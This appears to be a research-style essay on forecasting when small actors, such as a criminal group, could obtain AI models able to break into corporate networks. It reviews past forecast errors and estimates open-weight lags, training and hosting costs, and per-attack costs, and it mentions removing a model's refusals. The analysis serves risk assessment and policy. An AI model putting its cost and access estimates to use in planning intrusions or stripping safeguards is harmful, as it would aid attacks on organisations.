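Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts of what energy technologies would cost in 2019 with forecasts that extended past data. The second kind used either Moore's law, under which cost falls by a steady percentage each year, or Wright's law, under which it falls by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The researchers had both kinds of forecast, and actual costs, for six technologies. No forecast was made more than ten years in advance.

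For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both experts and models were higher than the actual cost. The models came closer, and the experts' ranges were narrower and missed the actual cost much more often. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from one of the institutes involved, cautions that this does not prove models are better in general. The technologies were few and related to one another, and some experts' ranges included the actual cost. The researchers think policies promoting clean energy probably sped up the fall in costs, an effect neither method could have predicted from past data.

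Expert forecasts of clean-technology costs have also tended to be too high. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes 1,100 expert forecasts about electric lorries that together implied battery packs would cost about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. Even if every forecast had dated from 2010, the duration ratio (forecast time divided by actual time) would be 2.9, and for forecasts from 2020 it would be 7.5. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that in 2020 wind-power experts expected future costs about 50 percent lower than experts had predicted five years earlier. *Clean technology cost projections* finds that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

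Part of the reason may be social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper?* that "experts risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80 percent fall in ten years, although solar prices had fallen that much. He also warned that prices can hit a floor, and solar prices did rise for a while in 2021 because a key material became expensive. Experts may do better when asked how complex and customised a technology's parts are, rather than how far its cost will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that uses their answers to work out the likely rate of cost decline from similar technologies. In tests on past data for three technologies, 83 to 100 percent of the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs.

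By the halving-time formula, how long a price barrier lasts is proportional to the price's halving time. If an expert thinks the price halves every three years and it halves every year and a half, the barrier lasts half as long as the expert expects, whatever the starting price.

This bias could explain only a minority of the record. Of the 11 forecasts with the verdict "sooner", at most four depended on how fast a cost would fall: Hartree's, the 1976 participant's and the two about matching Mythos Preview. Hartree underestimated demand at least as much as he misjudged price. Six others are about when the Soviet Union or China would build a bomb, and the last is about a leaked file.

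The DES forecasts also show a bias in the opposite direction. Diffie and Hellman started from too low a price, and Jueneman's date was 12 years too early. Experts who work on a problem they want others to take seriously may be as prone to underestimate its current cost as others are to underestimate how much that cost will fall.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that the public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would take six months took six to 18 months.

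| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
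| Share of work tasks done with AI | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast has a duration ratio of about 17, worse than the ratio for any of Groves's forecasts. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes an earlier study, which found that experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, which gives a ratio of about 2.7.

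Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. Progress sped up in 2024, and he guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also expected scores to rise by equal steps, but on an exponential trend, going from 2 to 4 percent takes about as long as going from 10 to 20. Experts could easily underestimate how fast a cost will fall for the same reason.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7. The median was also about right for a test of AI research engineering, but 20 points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where models scored 82 percent. Todd himself notes that progress has run at 70 to 90 percent of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress. Most forecasters also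 correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on the whole economy.

Whether forecasters overestimate or underestimate progress may depend on its pace. A 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting website Metaculus, cited by Open Philanthropy (2023), found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress to be faster than it was. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026, experts and superforecasters on the institute's monthly panel had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

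Todd scored forecasts of when the best models would reach a level, not of who would have access to them. But small actors usually get an AI capability some time after the leaders do, so an error about the leaders carries over to forecasts about small actors. Someone who took the 2054 estimate for the mathematics problem and added a few months for open-weight models to catch up would be off by decades, even if the few months were exactly right.

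## How to forecast when small actors will get an AI capability

Once a leading developer has a capability, the forecaster only has to estimate how long others will take to follow. The estimate takes seven steps and uses the date of the first model with the capability, the cost of its final training run, the small actor's budget, how fast the cost of matching the capability falls, and how long others took to match earlier models.

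1. State the capability, the standard and the class of actor, and choose the test that will settle the question.
2. Ask separately when that actor could use the capability, hold a copy of a model that has it, and create such a model.
3. List the routes to each and estimate a date for every route.
4. Take the earliest date under each question.
5. Widen the range to allow for how wrong such forecasts usually are.
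6. Add the time the actor needs to turn a model into a real effect.
7. List the events that would change the answer.

The output is a range of dates for each kind of access, another for the effect, and the conditions attached to them.

Suppose that on 1 January 2027 a company starts selling a closed model that takes over a simulated corporate network with active defenders in at least half its attempts. No earlier model can do this. The final training run cost $500 million. The small actor is a criminal group with ten members and $5 million.

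A start-up with the same money could use the model on the day it is released. If the price were too high, it might wait about three months, since *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) finds that today's budget models match the flagships of one quarter earlier on most tests of agents and professional work. If the developer sells only to registered organisations, the criminal group would have to steal an account or lie to get one. The developer could close that account, so the group wants its own copy of the model.

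### When the group could train its own model

If the cost of matching a capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, the halving-time formula gives a wait of log(*C*/*B*) / log *g* years, where *C* is the cost now and *B* is the group's budget. The ratio *C*/*B* is 100, so the wait is 3.3 years if the cost falls fourfold each year.

The fourfold rate comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which cites estimates that each year chips deliver about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar and algorithms need about a third as much. Together these give a 3.9-fold annual improvement. Other sources give very different rates. For the two that cover only algorithms and data, the table also includes a 1.5-fold annual improvement in chips.

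| Basis for the rate | Fall per year | Wait if all $5 million goes on the final run | Wait if $1 million does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproductions of GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold | 5.0 years | 6.8 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3.9-fold | 3.4 years | 4.6 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 15-fold | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, overall guess | 30-fold | 1.4 years | 1.8 years |

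The last column is more realistic because developers spend most of their computing on experiments. Moving from the slowest rate to the fastest shortens the wait by more than three years, while cutting the budget to a fifth lengthens it by at most 1.8 years. Even a critic who called the catch-up method unreliable gave the faster rates some support, forecasting in the discussion of that analysis that the computation needed to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year.

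But the fast rates are for developers who learn from a stronger model. The group would still depend on larger companies for a good open-weight model to start from and a stronger model to copy. If it trained a model from scratch, it should expect to wait at least 3.4 years.

The group could also spend less on training and more on each use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that using ten to 100 times more computation in training cuts the computation needed for each use about tenfold. If the reverse also holds, a $5 million to $50 million training run could produce a model that does the same task at ten times the usage cost. At the fourfold rate, the group would then wait between zero and 1.7 years. This is optimistic for a wholly new capability, because a smaller model may never succeed however long it runs.

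### When someone else will publish a copy

The group can also wait for an open-weight release. Past lags give a starting range for the wait. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb tracked 324 open models. The 23 that beat every earlier one had lags of 2.2 to 9.8 months.

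For a long, difficult task like this one, the short lags on general indexes are probably underestimates. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private tests and suggests it may be even longer on real work. AISI's hacking tests gave a lag of four to seven months. Seven months is a reasonable middle estimate.

In April 2026 the think tank IAPS used this method in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, assuming a seven-month lag. It forecast that America's adversaries could match Claude Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November, or sooner. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test in August. Both results came two or three months before the forecast dates, though neither GLM model did as well on every test.

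The width of the range should also come from the record. Of the forecasts up to ten years ahead that Fye and colleagues checked, only 38 or 39 percent were off by 30 percent of the forecast period or less. If errors follow a bell curve when measured as ratios, a range that contains the true value 80 percent of the time has to run from the middle estimate divided by 2.2 to the middle estimate multiplied by 2.2. For a middle estimate of seven months, that is about three to 15 months, or April 2027 to April 2028. This range includes all the lags between Chinese and American models.

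A leak or theft could give small actors a copy sooner. Meta's LLaMA leaked about a week after its release, but there are too few cases to estimate how often this happens, so the possibility is mainly a reason not to move the early end of the forecast range later.

### Why a fitted trend line is a weak guide

A forecaster might instead extend the trend in past lags. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divided the history of language models into eras and measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era. They found that this lag halved from one era to the next. It was 8.5 months in the reasoning era. In the current era of agents it was 4.8 months if the era began with Claude Opus 4.5, or six if it began with GPT-5.2. Six months is 71 percent of 8.5, so that starting point doesn't fit the halving rule. If the lag halved again,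 the next would be two to three months, but only three eras support the rule.

Analyses disagree even on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. By yaroslavvb's measure, it peaked in December 2024 and has narrowed since. *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was smallest in January 2025 and has grown since. The two analyses use different tests, and DeepSeek went from a conventional model to a reasoning model in January 2025.

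Dborin's trend line had the lag reaching zero on 3 December 2026. The forecast looked good in October, when Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index Dborin used (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. But on the same firm's long-run index, Raschka found that Kimi was still 93 days behind on the predicted date. A range built from past lags would have covered that result.

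A trend line also can't account for a minimum time, such as the three months or so that Epoch AI allows for a new training run. Developers can go faster by training an existing model further, as Moonshot did when it built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). This works only while the base model still has room to improve.

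### How much depends on a few publishers

The criminal group could get a copy after seven months but could only train its own model after 3.4 years, so the cost of training hardly affects when it gets the capability. Small actors have mostly got recent AI capabilities because a few large developers published model weights, so the forecast depends on whether those developers can and will keep publishing them.

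Cost matters for the publishers themselves. If the cost of matching a model falls fourfold to 15-fold a year, a rival that matches it after seven months still has to spend $100 million to $220 million on the final run. MiniMax spent about that much on all its research computing in a year. A company of its size would therefore have to distil or improve a model it already had, and few others could pay for the run.

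Suppose four equally able developers work independently, and there are even odds that at least one of them will publish a match within seven months. If three of them decided not to publish, the fourth would have even odds of publishing a match within 13 months, assuming the same spread of errors as before.

| Developers still publishing | Time until a copy is as likely as not |
|---|---|
| Four | 7 months |
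| Two | 9 months |
| One | 13 months |
| None | 3.4 years, when the group can train its own |

Real developers copy the same leaders and read one another's papers, so losing one or two probably matters even less than it would if they were independent, though losing the last one matters enormously.

Access to chips affects how often the developers can publish models. If a capability appears at a random moment, the average wait for a given company's next major release is half the interval between its releases. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects its interval to grow from six months to 12 if it loses all its overseas computing. That would lengthen the average wait by three months, though another developer could release a model with the capability sooner.

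### From holding a model to breaking into a company

A small actor with a copy of a model still needs enough hardware to run it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, the figure used earlier, they take up about 1.5 terabytes, which requires three of the rented eight-chip machines. At $24 an hour each, the machines cost about $52,000 a month. A student could not pay that for long, but the criminal group could pay it for eight years. For an individual with one gaming card, the forecast should also include the wait until a much smaller model can do the task.

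The attempts themselves would be cheap. AISI calculated that a long run with a closed model costs $85, so a model that succeeds half the time would cost $170 per success. Spending more can also improve results. IAPS reports that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' performance in AISI's simulated attacks by up to 59 percent.

The group still has to remove the model's refusals, connect it to hacking tools and find a way into a real company. Epoch AI published its Firefox exploits two months after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so a skilled team needs two months at most for a task of that kind. The need to organise may not hold criminals back much either. IAPS describes a single attacker who reportedly used AI in early 2026 against nine Mexican government organisations, broke into hundreds of servers in under two months and took hundreds of millions of records.

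Two months is a fair allowance for an attack on a weakly defended company, but far too short for a well-defended one, whose staff can respond in ways that no simulation includes. The defenders' speed also matters. A survey cited by IAPS found that only 15 percent of operators of industrial systems install security patches at least monthly.

The allowance would be much larger in biology. Even with excellent laboratory advice from a model, a group would still need materials, equipment and hands-on skill, as the 2026 trial with novices suggests. A forecaster should estimate those barriers from the history of the field, because the lag of open-weight models does not reflect them.

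### Reasons to expect longer lags

Past lags leave out the time between the end of a model's training and its release, and developers may start to keep their best models for themselves. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 was released 218 days after its training ended, and that Claude Fable was released 114 days after Mythos's training ended. If the $500 million model were held back for 114 to 218 days, the criminal group would get its copy 11 to 14 months after the capability first existed. If the developer never sold the model, rivals would have no answers to distil and might not know what was possible.

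AI may also speed up the leaders' research more than anyone else's. Epoch AI calls this a wildcard, because the richest companies can run the most copies of the best models. If AI doubled the leaders' pace for a year while followers kept theirs, a four-month lag would grow to 16 months of the followers' work. There are early signs of a speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex finished very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2 percent to 8 percent in a year. It also summarises a study by Phil Trammell, who argues that dividing work among millions of AI researchers and recombining the results could hold progress back.

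Stricter controls could slow the followers directly. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November 2026 that the US government and American AI companies were both clamping down on the methods Chinese developers had relied on. Before the latest rule, Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, had said that the gap might actually be widening.

Finally, publishers can stop releasing model weights. Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* that Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on 16 November without weights, unlike its earlier flagships. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, found that Chinese developers use several strategies to make money from open models, and called the long-term viability of those strategies uncertain.

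### Reasons to expect similar lags

Open models have stayed only months behind despite chip controls from 2022, secrecy about reasoning methods from 2024, and Meta's retreat. Cloutier and colleagues explain this as a cycle in which a leader makes a breakthrough and pulls ahead, then others work out what it did and the gap closes until the next breakthrough. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. In both accounts, open models always trail the best closed models, but rarely by much.

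Some developers also have a practical reason to publish their models' weights. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it announced Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Since the weights are public, other companies can host the model and spread it for Moonshot. A chip shortage could therefore make a company more willing to publish, even as it makes the next model harder to train. Stanford HAI also notes that the Chinese government supports open-weight development.

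Alibaba's decision mattered less because Moonshot had published a strong alternative, Kimi, twelve days earlier. Stan reports that Kimi scored 67.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 48.5 for Qwen4-Max, though Alibaba's model did well on another coding test. American rules do not currently prevent their release either. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking skills does not cover open models so far.

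Lags are more likely to resemble past ones over the next year, because several developers already have good base models and a record of publishing them. Past lags become a weaker guide further ahead, because AI-run research, chip shortages and commercial pressure could all grow. For a forecast three years ahead, they are little better than a guess.

This kind of uncertainty mainly affects the late end of the range. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that nobody publishes a match, in which case the group has to train its own. The middle estimate moves only from seven months to nine and the early end hardly changes, but the late end jumps from 15 months to about four years.

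| Question | Earliest route | Middle estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, by a start-up | the developer's service | January 2027 | immediate if the developer accepts it |
| Hold a copy, by the criminal group | open-weight release | October 2027 | April 2027 to early 2031 |
| Create a model, by the criminal group | training from scratch | May 2030 | mid-2028 to mid-2034 |
| Break into a weakly defended company | a private copy | December 2027 | June 2027 to early 2031 |

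### What would change the forecast

A forecaster should write down in advance which observations would support each case, so that a single impressive release doesn't settle the matter.

| Observation | If past lags persist | If they are growing |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's next major release | about January 2027 | July 2027 or later |
| Lag on private tests | ten months or less | more than a year |
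| Developers publishing weights within six months of the leaders | several | one or none |
| Time from the end of training to sale | about four to seven months | longer, or no sale at all |
| Alibaba's next flagship | open weights again | closed, and other developers follow |

Several of these can change for more than one reason. Moonshot might miss January because it lacks chips, because distillation has become harder, or because it wants a bigger model. The number of publishers is the most useful observation for the criminal group's forecast, since the late end of the range depends on it. The date should also change if someone publishes a model that passes the stated test early, or if the developer reports that a copy of its weights has been stolen. After a theft, the remaining question is who has the copy.
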